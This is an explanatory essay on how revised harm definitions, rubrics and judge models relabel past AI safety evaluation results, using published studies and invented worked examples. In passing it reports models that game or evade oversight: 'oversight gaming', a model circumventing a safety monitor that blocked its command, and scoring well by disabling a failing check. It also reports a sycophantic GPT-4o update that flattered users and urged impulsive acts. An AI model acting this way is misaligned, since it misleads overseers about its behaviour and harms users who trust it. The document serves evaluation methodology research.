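# When revised safety standards reclassify past AI model behaviour

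## What does it mean for a new standard to reclassify an old result?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves acceptably when a user asks for something harmful, or when a task gives the model an opening to do damage. Developers run these tests before they release a model and publish the results in a system card, which also describes the model's safeguards. Universities and government institutes run their own tests. Most tests sort each piece of behaviour into safe or unsafe and report a percentage. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (public, standardised sets of test tasks) and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass–fail proportions.

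A new standard reclassifies an old result when it changes the result's label, for example from safe to unsafe, even though the response and the model are the same as before. This can happen when developers rewrite their content policies, replace a grading program or fix bugs in the grading. Whoever keeps the record must then decide whether to leave the old result, re-score it, annotate it or withdraw it. Accountants face a similar choice when a reporting standard changes, and they have written detailed rules for it.

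### From a response to a published claim

In one example, a user asks how someone could use a data breach to obtain private information, and the model replies with a general explanation but no instructions. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that scorers disagreed on prompts of this kind. A scorer applies the grading rules and can be a person, a program, or a judge model, which is a second language model that grades the first.

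The prompt came from a set that the test's designers wrote to cover a harm taxonomy, which is a list of defined harm categories. This one belongs under privacy. The response depends on the model and its settings. The scorer compares the response with a rubric, which NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each. (NAAIMES is a network in which nine countries and the European Union work on methods for testing AI.) If the rubric produces a grade instead of a label, a cut-off converts the grade into a label. In HEx-PHI, one of five benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared, a judge model rates responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and their study counts 4 and above as unsafe. A response rated 3 therefore counts as safe, but it would count as unsafe if the cut-off were 3. Adding up the labels gives an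 aggregate score, which becomes the basis for a claim such as "unsafe responses fell by a third".

The criteria consist of the definition of harm, the rubric, the scorer and the cut-off. All five benchmarks take their harm categories from AI providers' usage policies, yet their criteria differ a good deal. HarmEval's scorer flags any reply that raises an ethical concern, ForbiddenQuestions' scorer flags almost any answer, and JailbreakBench's scorer flags only replies that give specific harmful detail. The reply about data breaches would plausibly fail the first two tests and pass JailbreakBench. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore call safety scores "protocol-dependent measurements" rather than properties of a model.

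Developers' own figures also depend on the standard applied. A leading metric in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. If OpenAI rewrites those policies, the same conversations can produce a different rate.

### Where a revision enters

In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow a four-level scheme from social scientists, who have long had to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as democracy or media bias. The top level is the background concept, the whole loose cluster of meanings people attach to a term. The second is the systematized concept, an explicit definition that ties the term to things one can observe. The third level consists of the measurement instruments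 (classifiers, annotation guidelines, scoring rules and aggregation procedures), and the fourth consists of the measurements themselves.

The running example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every notion of what demeaning means. A team might systematize it by picking women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and defining demeaning text through countable patterns of language, such as equating a group with an animal. The instrument might be trained annotators, their guidelines and a rule for summing their counts, and the measurement is the total.

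Suppose that, after the results are out, people with disabilities point out that the definition is missing a pattern, calling them "inspirational". Adding it changes the definition, or systematized concept, and some outputs that scored zero no longer do. Or suppose an auditor finds a bug that drops one pattern's count from the sum. Fixing the bug changes the instrument but not the definition. Wallach and colleagues use both cases to separate conceptual debates (is this the right definition?) from operational ones (does the instrument measure what the definition describes?). The two repairs look the same in a table of old and new scores, since both raise the total.

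A shift in the background concept, such as the public coming to see some kind of reply as harmful, does not change an old score until somebody writes the new view into a definition or a rubric. The measurement, at the lowest level, normally changes only because something above it has changed.

Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning practitioners tend to go straight from a background concept, such as harm, to an instrument, such as a rubric, without writing down a definition. If the rubric is the only record of what harm meant, someone rereading old results under an edited rubric cannot easily tell whether the edit changed the definition of harm or improved its detection. Moving HEx-PHI's cut-off from 4 to 3, for example, could be a stricter standard or a fix for a judge model that grades too leniently.

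### Four reasons for a changed label

The simplest reason for reclassifying an old result is that the definition of harm has changed. When OpenAI simulated the use of GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent, it raised the number of categories of misaligned behaviour it tracked from 6 to 11. A session that was not flagged under six categories may well be flagged under eleven, and neither result is a mistake. Renaming a category does not by itself have this effect. When OpenAI renamed its "violence" category "gore", it stated that the underlying evaluation had not changed. Some revisions fall between these two cases. The Astra card replaces the label "undermining evaluation validity" with "oversight gaming", for cases in which a model reasons about how it is being graded or monitored and acts on that reasoning in a way that invalidates the test. OpenAI presents the new term as a more specific description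 of what it measures. Only a review of the old cases could show whether any would be excluded under the new wording.

Sometimes the definition stays the same but the measuring technique changes. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) separate the stored record of a run from the "reporting rule", the procedure that turns the record into a score. They regraded preserved outputs from several benchmarks under different rules. On τ-bench, a test of agents that use software tools, the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet depended on the grader, even though both graders were meant to detect success at the same tasks.

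An old label can also be wrong by the standard of its own day. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, 2026) documents a clear case in VLA-Arena, a public leaderboard for models that control robots. VLA-Arena adds to a robot's cost score for events such as an object falling over, and readers take a lower cost to mean a safer robot. Jiang ran the released scoring code on a robot that never moved. The code recorded teapots as fallen in 87% of trials, and a set of stationary objects as fallen in all 1,950, because it compared each object with a stored starting position that did not match the real one. For the stationary objects, the stored position was about 7 cm too high. The code also added cost for falls only when the robot completed its task, so more capable robots looked more dangerous.

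Jiang then scored the same recorded runs with both the released code and its replacement. The released code gave the model π0 a higher average cost than the model SmolVLA, 6.4 against 3.9, but the replacement gave π0 1.1 and SmolVLA 15.3. Figures for 26 of the leaderboard's 30 entries are consistent with the faulty code.

Even in this case, the revision that its developers labelled a "bug fix" also changed what counts as a fall and when falls are penalized. The faulty code could register a fall when an object dropped more than 5 cm. The replacement checks only whether the object has tilted more than 30 degrees, and it also penalizes falls in failed attempts. Jiang declines to treat either ordering as a safety ranking, which seems right.

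The remaining reason is that new facts about the episode come to light, which can happen without any change in the criteria. Masters and colleagues went back to the published records of GAP, a project on the safety of tool-using agents, and found that in 20.6% of the responses certified as safe, the agent had made forbidden tool calls. The calls were in the record, but the original report had not included that analysis. NAAIMES recommends reading transcripts for a related reason, which is that a model may have scored well by looking up answers online or disabling a failing check. Strictly, correcting a result this way is not a reclassification, because no standard changed. But it affects a published number in the same way, so a rule for old results has to cover it.

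Similarly, accountants distinguish between changed policies, changed estimates and errors because each calls for different treatment of the old figure.

None of these reasons involves a change in the model. A new model produces new responses, and the labels on the old ones stay the same. Reclassification is easy to confuse with a change of model because different versions can share a product name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while the July version of the same name remained in use in OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI distinguishes the two by month and warns that its comparison figures for earlier models come from their latest versions, so they may differ from the figures at launch.

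### Model A and model B

A change of criteria can distort a comparison between models, as an invented example shows. A developer tests model A on 1,000 prompts and finds 40 unsafe responses under criteria v1. A year later it tests the successor, model B, on the same prompts and finds 60 under criteria v2. The published figures suggest that unsafe responses have risen by half. But when the developer rescores A's saved responses under v2, it finds 90 unsafe, more than B's 60.

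| Unsafe responses per 1,000 prompts | Criteria v1 | Criteria v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 90 |
| Model B | unknown | 60 |

Under v2, B gave 30 fewer unsafe responses than A, a fall of one third. The apparent rise of 20 came from the stricter criteria adding 50 to A's count and the change of model removing 30. NAAIMES advises evaluators always to compare outputs under the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders.

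A test of statistical significance would not have revealed the error, because the false deterioration is significant at the usual 5% level. If 40 in 1,000 and 60 in 1,000 are treated as two independent samples, they differ by 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 3.9.

The same thing happens in real evaluations. *WorkBench* tests capability on office tasks rather than safety. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 57% after the maintainers corrected the test, although the model had not changed. Someone comparing a 2024 score with a 2026 score could mistake those eight points for progress in AI.

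The comparison also depends on B's v1 count, which is missing from the table. If B had 30 unsafe responses under v1, it is safer than A under both sets of criteria. If it had 50, it is worse than A under v1 and better under v2, so "B is safer" is true only for someone who accepts v2. Individual labels are also needed to see how many responses changed in each direction, because the totals show only the net change. A's rise from 40 to 90 might mean that 50 safe responses became unsafe, or that 65 did while 15 unsafe responses became safe.

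The figure of 90 came from re-scoring, which means applying new criteria to stored responses. Re-running means getting new responses from the old model and scoring those. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models against Australian clinical policy, has done both. Its maintainers converted nine questions to a forced-choice format and ran every model again on them. When they later corrected the answer key on acute rheumatic fever, they re-scored the stored responses without running the models again.

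Re-running an evaluation introduces chance variation, and sometimes the test itself has changed too. The Astra card gives two figures for how often GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a safety monitor that had blocked its command. The main text gives 5%, and an appendix gives 7.3%, measured after OpenAI slightly updated the evaluation and ran it again. These two figures cannot show how much of the difference is due to the update.

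Re-scoring is cleaner but can fail too. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examines τ²-bench, another test of tool-using agents, where re-scoring is the official way to keep old runs comparable. In one re-scoring, the replay lacked the tools that the simulated user had originally used, so every replayed call to them failed, but the scoring continued with only warnings. The 90 in the table therefore needs the same checks as the 40.

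### Choices for the old figure

If the 90 is sound, the developer can keep A's published figure at 40, re-score A and publish 90 instead, or show both figures, each with its criteria. It can also keep the 40 and add a note on what changed and why, or declare a break in series, a marked point after which figures are not comparable with earlier ones.

How to report the old result should depend on why the label changed, even though the arithmetic is the same whatever the reason. If v2 widened the definition of harm, 40 was a correct count of what v1 covered, and replacing it without comment would hide the standard under which the developer released A. If v1's scorer was broken, 40 was never correct, and leaving it unmarked keeps an error in circulation.

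OpenAI used several of these treatments in the Astra card alone. It replaced Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health answers, and added a dated note that a misconfiguration had affected the earlier values. For the updated alignment tests, it kept the old figures, added new ones in the appendix and put a pointer in the main text. It removed one comparison plot to reduce confusion. OpenAI also warns that readers should generally not compare scores from earlier system cards directly with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. That amounts to a break in series, and OpenAI provides nothing to link the old and new scores for models that the new tables leave out.

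Different readers of evaluation reports need different figures. The call for comments on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft testing guide from the US standards institute NIST, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists, researchers and technical staff among the reports' users. Regulators are also among these readers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell note that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most consequential general-purpose models to evaluate them, and that California's SB 53 has a similar emphasis.

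A developer deciding whether to release B needs to compare 90 with 60, as does a company that bought A because of the 40 and still runs it. A regulator asking whether the developer acted reasonably when it released A has to start from the 40, because the 90 did not yet exist. If the v1 scorer was faulty, the regulator will also ask when the developer found out. Researchers following a trend over several years will find the stored responses more useful than either number, because they can use them to score A and B under any criteria they like and fill in the empty cell.

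## Why do definitions of harm change, and should past behaviour be judged by the later one?

Developers revise their definitions of harm when they notice a harm they had not tested for, when people use models in a new way, when the law changes, or when users complain that a model refuses too much. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), a study of content moderation at Google, notes that moderation policies can also change rapidly with new product features, regulations and emerging threats. The reason for a revision matters when judging old results, because a developer that overlooked a known harm is in a different position from one that nobody had warned.

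### Widening and narrowing at OpenAI

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that no release test tracked sycophancy, and that the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had also seen more people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. It then added sycophancy to its release tests.

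Strictly speaking, this was a new test for an existing rule, because the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

A clearer widening came that October, when OpenAI added two subjects to its standard safety tests. One was emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot at the expense of the user's relationships or obligations. The other was mental health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis and mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the results of both tests on the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model, which the company had launched before the tests existed. That version gave acceptable responses in 50.7% of the emotional reliance cases and 27.3% of the mental health cases. The 3 October version scored 97.6% and 92.6%.

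These figures come from re-running the old model, because OpenAI had no August results on these tests to re-score. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low August scores partly reflect the choice of prompts. The company warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

OpenAI widened its restrictions again on 30 October 2026. It plans to limit what ChatGPT says about weapons and security systems to users it classifies as teenagers, even in chats that seem harmless (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards*, 2026). Under a rule like this, the same answer can be acceptable for an adult and unacceptable for a 15-year-old, so evaluators can re-score an old answer only if the evaluation record includes the user's age.

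OpenAI has loosened definitions too. In February 2025 it revised the Model Spec so that people could use its models without "arbitrary restrictions" (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). Wilkins reports in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* that the company had previously prohibited all sexual content, but the revised document prohibited only sexual content involving minors. Wilkins adds that users had spent months begging for looser limits. Such complaints concern over-refusal, in which a model turns down requests it could safely answer.

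ChatGPT changed less than OpenAI's Model Spec did. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that OpenAI had repeatedly postponed its "adult mode", had set no launch date, and still restricted erotic content in ChatGPT. Two scorers could therefore label the same erotic reply differently if one used the Model Spec and the other used the product's restrictions.

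The loosening also complicated OpenAI's claim of progress. The company reported that its models followed the Model Spec much better than its best system of May 2024 had, and conceded that policy updates might explain some of the difference. (Developers can also narrow a definition in order to improve a score, which is a separate problem.)

New law has a less direct effect. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, cite the Act's concern with psychological harm as evidence that regulators now view safety more broadly. They add that the Act does not define psychological harm. A developer that wants to test for it has to write its own definition, and may have to revise that definition once courts or regulators settle on theirs.

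### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual expansion of concepts related to harm, such as abuse, trauma and prejudice. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) illustrates it with bullying. In the 1970s the word referred to aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. Its meaning then expanded horizontally to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning, online intimidation and mistreatment of adults at work, and vertically to milder behaviour, such as unintentional or one-off acts.

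Fearnley and Habli find both horizontal and vertical expansion in AI safety. They start from safety engineers' definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. The horizontal additions include systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software, and the risk of human extinction. The vertical additions include effects on mood and emotional wellbeing that fall short of severe psychological injury. OpenAI's emotional reliance test fits best with the vertical additions.

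Fearnley and Habli credit the expansion with encouraging developers to consider a wider range of risks and to state which ones they mean. They also report complaints that the word "safety" now covers too much, including a remark by the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas that a 2023 international declaration had stretched it to "pretty much all values under the sun". They do not say whether the expansion is progress.

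Concept creep is mainly a reason to avoid vague instructions for AI raters. A rater told only to flag "harmful" replies will use the word's current meaning, and may flag milder replies than a rater would have ten years earlier. A judge model learns the meanings of words from its training text, so replacing an old judge with a newer one might have a similar effect. But Haslam's evidence is about how whole societies use words over decades. It does not show that any particular rater has become stricter, or that a stricter rubric is a mistake.

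### When bad cases become rare

Individual judgement can shift much faster. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, ran seven experiments on what happens to people's standards when the thing they are looking for becomes scarce. In the simplest, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and decided whether each was blue. For some students, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, that share fell in steps after the 200th dot, reaching 6% from the 351st onwards. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the students whose share stayed at half hardly changed their judgements.

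The effect persisted even when the researchers told students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked students to stay consistent. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent students reduced it but did not remove it. When blue dots became more common instead, the students' idea of blue narrowed.

The last experiment is closer to safety evaluation. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as members of a research ethics board and approve or reject 240 proposed studies. The researchers had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. In one ambiguous proposal, participants would receive a plant that causes itching and be told that it relieves itching. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from one third to about 4%, and those students became more likely to reject the ambiguous ones. The regression coefficient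 for the shift was 5.10, with a 95% interval of 3.09 to 7.10. The interval excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the coefficient does not translate directly into a percentage of proposals.

In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) used the same design with 138 students, who judged whether statements such as "A person has few social contacts and tends to withdraw" described mental illness. As clear cases became rare, the students' concept of mental illness widened. The effect was small, and the researchers estimated the study's power to detect it at only 65%.

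Human raters could plausibly do the same with AI responses. As models improve, raters see fewer clearly unsafe replies and may start to flag borderline ones that they would once have passed. The measured rate of unsafe replies would then fall by less than the true rate, even though nobody had changed the criteria. However, the students in these studies had no rubric and worked for a single session, so professional raters who apply written rules for months may behave differently.

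Feedback can reverse the effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online and analysed data from 51 people, each of whom worked both with and without feedback. When blue dots became rare, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue if they got no feedback, as before, but fewer if they were told after each dot whether they were right. Raters whose supervisors regularly check their ratings against reference answers might therefore become too lenient and miss rare unsafe replies.

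The evidence on machines also differs from Levari's result. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, trained a very small neural network on a similar task and found that it favoured whichever category had become common. It recognised 61% of the items in the rare category and nearly all of those in the common one. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports that language models are more likely to label sentences harmful when a prompt contains more harmful sentences, whereas Levari's students became stricter when bad cases were scarce.

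Neither study tested a judge model that grades responses one at a time. If the judge gets each response in a fresh prompt, it has no earlier ones for comparison, so this kind of drift should not arise. The standards of the people who write its rubric can still drift, since they too see fewer bad cases as models improve.

Developers also make their tests harder on purpose. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it introduced harder prompts because models had come close to the maximum score on its earlier tests. Harder prompts can keep the measured failure rate from falling as models improve, even if raters don't change their standards.

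### The case for and against the later standard

Suppose that in August 2025 a user described a delusion to ChatGPT and the model encouraged it. The damage would have been the same whether or not OpenAI had a test for it. Anyone who wants to know how well the August version handled such conversations needs the later test, because no standard test for them existed at the time. Buyers comparing an old model with a new one also need to judge both by the same criteria, and the old criteria may not cover the harms they now worry about.

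A developer can reply that it could not have followed a rule that nobody had written, but the strength of this reply depends on the case. It is weak for sycophancy, because the rule was already in the Model Spec and some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Emotional reliance is harder to judge. OpenAI was researching it but had not made it part of the release process, and when it updated the Model Spec that October, it described the changes as making longstanding goals more explicit. The reply is strongest for the 2026 restrictions on what teenagers can learn about weapons, because they cover chats that seem harmless, and a developer had little reason in 2025 to treat answers in such chats as failures.

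The developer might add that the new definition reflects a change of fashion. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes two common views of society's growing attention to harm, one that people are recognising harms they used to ignore and the other that they have become over-sensitive. Expert opinion does not always settle the matter. OpenAI had clinicians judge whether its models' replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable, and the clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, according to the company's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). That is enough agreement to support a test, but many individual labels remain open to dispute.

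A later standard can also be more lenient. If a model wrote erotica for an adult in 2024, against the policy of the time, the reply would be acceptable under the February 2025 Model Spec. Always replacing the earlier standard with the later one would therefore clear old failures as well as expose new ones. The original label is still informative because it records that the model did something its developer had tried to prevent, which is a safety concern whatever one thinks of erotica.

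### Describing without blaming

One solution is to separate descriptions of past behaviour from judgements about who was at fault. The responses and the criteria are enough to establish that the August version gave acceptable responses in 50.7% of cases on the October test. Whether OpenAI was careless in August also depends on what the company knew, what it could have found out and what it could have done. OpenAI's addendum separates the two questions fairly well. It prints the August scores next to the October ones and notes that the tests were not available when the August version launched.

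A dated description also avoids part of the argument over whether definitions of harm merely follow fashion. The 50.7% figure still correctly reports performance on the October 2025 test even if people later decide the test was too strict. It does not show that the other 49.3% of responses harmed anyone, because that depends on whether the definition is a good one.

Lawyers have long made a similar distinction. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bars states from convicting people of acts that were not crimes at the time. Legislators may still condemn the acts and ban them from then on. In civil cases, US courts presume that a new statute does not apply to past conduct unless Congress clearly says otherwise. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court treated a statute as retroactive if it attaches new legal consequences to completed events.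 By that test, re-scoring an old model is harmless as long as the new score has no consequences.

Under the same Article 15, an offender also benefits if legislators later reduce the penalty, but harsher changes to criminal law do not apply to past conduct. This makes sense as protection for a defendant, but a safety record should not follow the same rule, because it would remove old failures whenever a definition narrowed and leave them out whenever it widened.

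Under the European Union's 1985 product liability directive, a producer can escape liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the state-of-the-art or development-risk defence. The absence of a written rule is not enough if the defect could have been discovered. OpenAI would struggle to make a similar argument about its GPT-4o update, since it recognised the problem within days of the release. Accounting has a related rule, which forbids the use of hindsight when revising past estimates.

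However, the standard at launch is not always the right one to judge a developer by. The product liability directive that the European Union adopted in 2024 to replace its earlier one explicitly covers software and takes account of the period in which a manufacturer keeps control of a product after selling it. Developers that run models on their own servers can usually change or withdraw them at any time. If a developer learns in October that a model encourages delusions and leaves it running until March, the October standard is a fair basis for blame from then on.

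The separation fails when a description has automatic consequences. Take the invented model A from the previous section, which gave 40 unsafe responses per 1,000 under criteria v1 and 90 under v2. Suppose a contract entitles the customer to a refund if the rate exceeds 5%. Re-scoring A under v2 raises its rate from 4% to 9% and triggers the refund, although A behaves exactly as it did when both sides signed. The developer pays as if it had broken a promise, even though nobody has accused it of anything. The parties can avoid this by naming the version of the criteria in the contract. A regulator that limits unsafe responses can likewise name the version it uses to assess past compliance, and apply v2 to models that remain in service after a stated date.

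Rankings are harder to fix because readers decide the consequences themselves. If model A ranks below model B under v2, A's developer may lose customers and some of its reputation. The loss of customers is fair if the v2 test suits the buyer's use, since someone choosing a model today is affected by A's unsafe replies regardless of what its developer knew at the time. The damage to reputation is harder to defend, because B's developer may have seen v2 before training its model and A's developer could not have. Comparing how careful the two developers were would require judging each by what it could have known when it released its model.

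## How much can the criteria alone change a safety score?

In the invented example, stricter criteria raised model A's count from 40 unsafe responses per 1,000 to 90. Real scorers can disagree about the same responses by much more than that. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers keep the responses fixed and change only the scoring.

### Five sets of prompts, five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied five benchmarks, each with a set of prompts and a scorer. They paired every set of prompts with every scorer, which gave 25 combinations, including the five benchmarks as released. They ran all 25 on 13 open models: four popular chat models, three "abliterated" models (edited to remove their tendency to refuse), and six models that people had trained further, some for finance or medicine.

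Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that same answer. Any difference between two scorers' grades on the same prompts must therefore come from the scorers, not from chance variation in the answers.

The scorers disagreed widely about the answers to ForbiddenQuestions' prompts:

| Scorer | Unsafe rate for the same answers |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
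| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

The 97% is an extreme case. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also flagged nearly every answer to the other benchmarks' prompts, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out when they ranked the models. The other four scorers still differ by almost a factor of four.

The scorer also seemed to matter more than the prompts. A model's unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when only the scorer changed, compared with 9.9 when only the prompts changed. But the spread across scorers was larger for only 8 of the 13 models, and the p-value was 0.05, at the usual limit for significance. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive, and 13 models are too few to support a stronger claim.

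Rankings were stable at the extremes. Google's Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models in every combination, and two of the abliterated models stayed among the four least safe. Models in the middle moved a good deal, and one finance model's rank varied by nine places. These shifts reflect changes in the prompts as well as the scorers. They matter because a buyer is more likely to choose between two middling models than between the best and the worst.

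Agreement also depended on the kind of harm. For each category, Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how different benchmarks ranked the models, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. It averaged 0.84 for fraud and 0.85 for adult content, but only 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. A benchmark's privacy ranking was much closer to its own rankings for other harms (0.69) than to another benchmark's privacy ranking. A benchmark's fraud ranking was also close to its own rankings for other harms (0.81), so the benchmarks may agree on fraud mainly because they agree on which models are permissive in general.

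None of this measures a revision directly. The five benchmarks differ by design, whereas two versions of one developer's criteria usually share most of their text, so the gap between 97% and 12% is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary revision. Each scorer also combines a judge model, instructions, a rubric and a cut-off, and the experiment cannot show which matters most. The basic finding also holds in a much larger sample. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared two widely used safety judges on 5,269,564 responses and found disagreements that can change which model ranks as safer.

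### Changes of wording and changes of meaning

Zhang's (2026) experiment in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* is closer to a real revision. Zhang wrote twelve sets of instructions for one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. All twelve defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. They differed in wording, in whether the judge had to check a response claim by claim, and in whether they described the judge as a safety expert. The judge then applied each set to the same responses, which six models had given to 400 harmful requests.

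DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the twelve sets of instructions, and phrasing alone changed it by up to 20.1 percentage points. GPT-4.1's rate stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. DeepSeek V3 ranked worst under every set, but the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the wording.

Most of the variation came from copyright, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the test, so they alone could move the overall rate by about 10 points. Zhang argues that the copyright rate varied so much because people can reasonably disagree about whether, for example, paraphrasing a protected text is harmful. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, though the 4.3-point variation for chemical and biological harm is large relative to its average rate of 5.5%. Zhang had no human labels to compare with, so the study cannot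 show which wording gives the right answer.

Judge models can also fail to adjust their labels when the definition really changes. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judge models altered safety definitions. One definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a sensitive subject unsafe, even a request for self-harm support services. On a set of 779 prompts in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their labels, but on average they changed about 5%. They were about as accurate with no definition as with the standard one.

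The judges apparently understood the new definitions. When the researchers removed the word "safety" and asked the judges to choose between "class 1" and "class 2" under the same rules, the judges changed more than twice as many labels. Alloula and colleagues conclude that judges learn what counts as unsafe during safety training, and that written instructions have trouble overriding this. But they also cite a study of four judges in which some did follow a simple change from a strict definition to a lenient one.

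Given the results of the two experiments, it is risky to infer a revision's effect from the change in the score. A developer might clarify its rubric without meaning to change anything and see the unsafe rate jump by ten points. It might also adopt a much broader definition of harm, see almost no change, and wrongly conclude that its old models already met the new standard. In both cases, someone has to read a sample of the relabelled responses to find out what happened.

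### Taxonomy drift

Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, proposes measuring "taxonomy drift", the proportion of fixed prompt–response pairs whose category changes under a revision that is supposed to preserve what the test measures. The measure excludes cases in which the model gave a different response, because those reflect a change in the model's behaviour.

The numbers here are invented because Reynolds has not yet had a revision to test the measure on. In this example, a developer rewrites its definition of privacy harm, says the new wording only clarifies the old, and relabels 100 stored responses.

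| Old label | New label: safe | New label: privacy | New label: fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 74 | 5 | 1 | 80 |
| Privacy | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Fraud | 1 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 79 | 11 | 10 | 100 |

The label stayed the same for 74 + 6 + 7 = 87 responses and changed for the other 13, so taxonomy drift is 13%. The unsafe rate rose only from 20% to 21%, because the six responses that changed from safe to unsafe were nearly offset by five that changed from unsafe to safe. The remaining two moved from privacy to fraud.

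The 13% figure makes the old and new criteria look a little more alike than they are, because most of the responses were never borderline. Half of the 12 responses that the developer originally classified as privacy now have a different label, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the new definition of privacy means the same as the old one.

Some labels would change even if the definitions stayed the same, because neither people nor judge models are perfectly consistent. The developer therefore needs a baseline, which it can get by relabelling the same responses under the old definition. If 10 labels change then, a drift of 13% is weak evidence that the new wording had an effect. Reynolds treats this consistency as a separate measure.

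When only the unsafe rates are available, they still give a minimum for the number of changed labels. Going from 13.3% to 37.5%, as DeepSeek V3 did in Zhang's experiment, requires about 24% of the labels to change, and more if some changed in the opposite direction. (Reynolds would class a reworded judge prompt as a change of measurement rather than of taxonomy, but the arithmetic is the same.)

The measure does not suit revisions that are meant to change what the criteria mean. OpenAI's move from 6 to 11 categories of misaligned behaviour, for instance, was meant to change labels. The measure is better suited to the company's switch to the label "oversight gaming", which OpenAI presents as only a more specific description. Alloula and colleagues also counted changed labels, but in their case a low number was a failure, because it meant the judges had not followed the new definition.

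### Scorers that change without notice

A scorer can change without its users knowing. Perspective, a free Google tool that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1, became a standard scorer for language models, but Google retrained it from time to time and did not announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on about 100,000 prompts taken from web pages. Other researchers had scored the prompts by September 2020, and Pozzobon's team scored them again in February 2023. The number scoring above 0.5, the usual cut-off for "toxic", had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 had gone the other way.

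Updates to Perspective distorted comparisons between models on HELM, a public leaderboard. HELM scored each model's output only once, when it added the model, so older entries had scores from older, generally harsher versions of Perspective. In April 2023, less than six months after HELM launched, Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the stored output of all 37 models. The share of output rated toxic changed for 13 models, and the rank changed for 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd.

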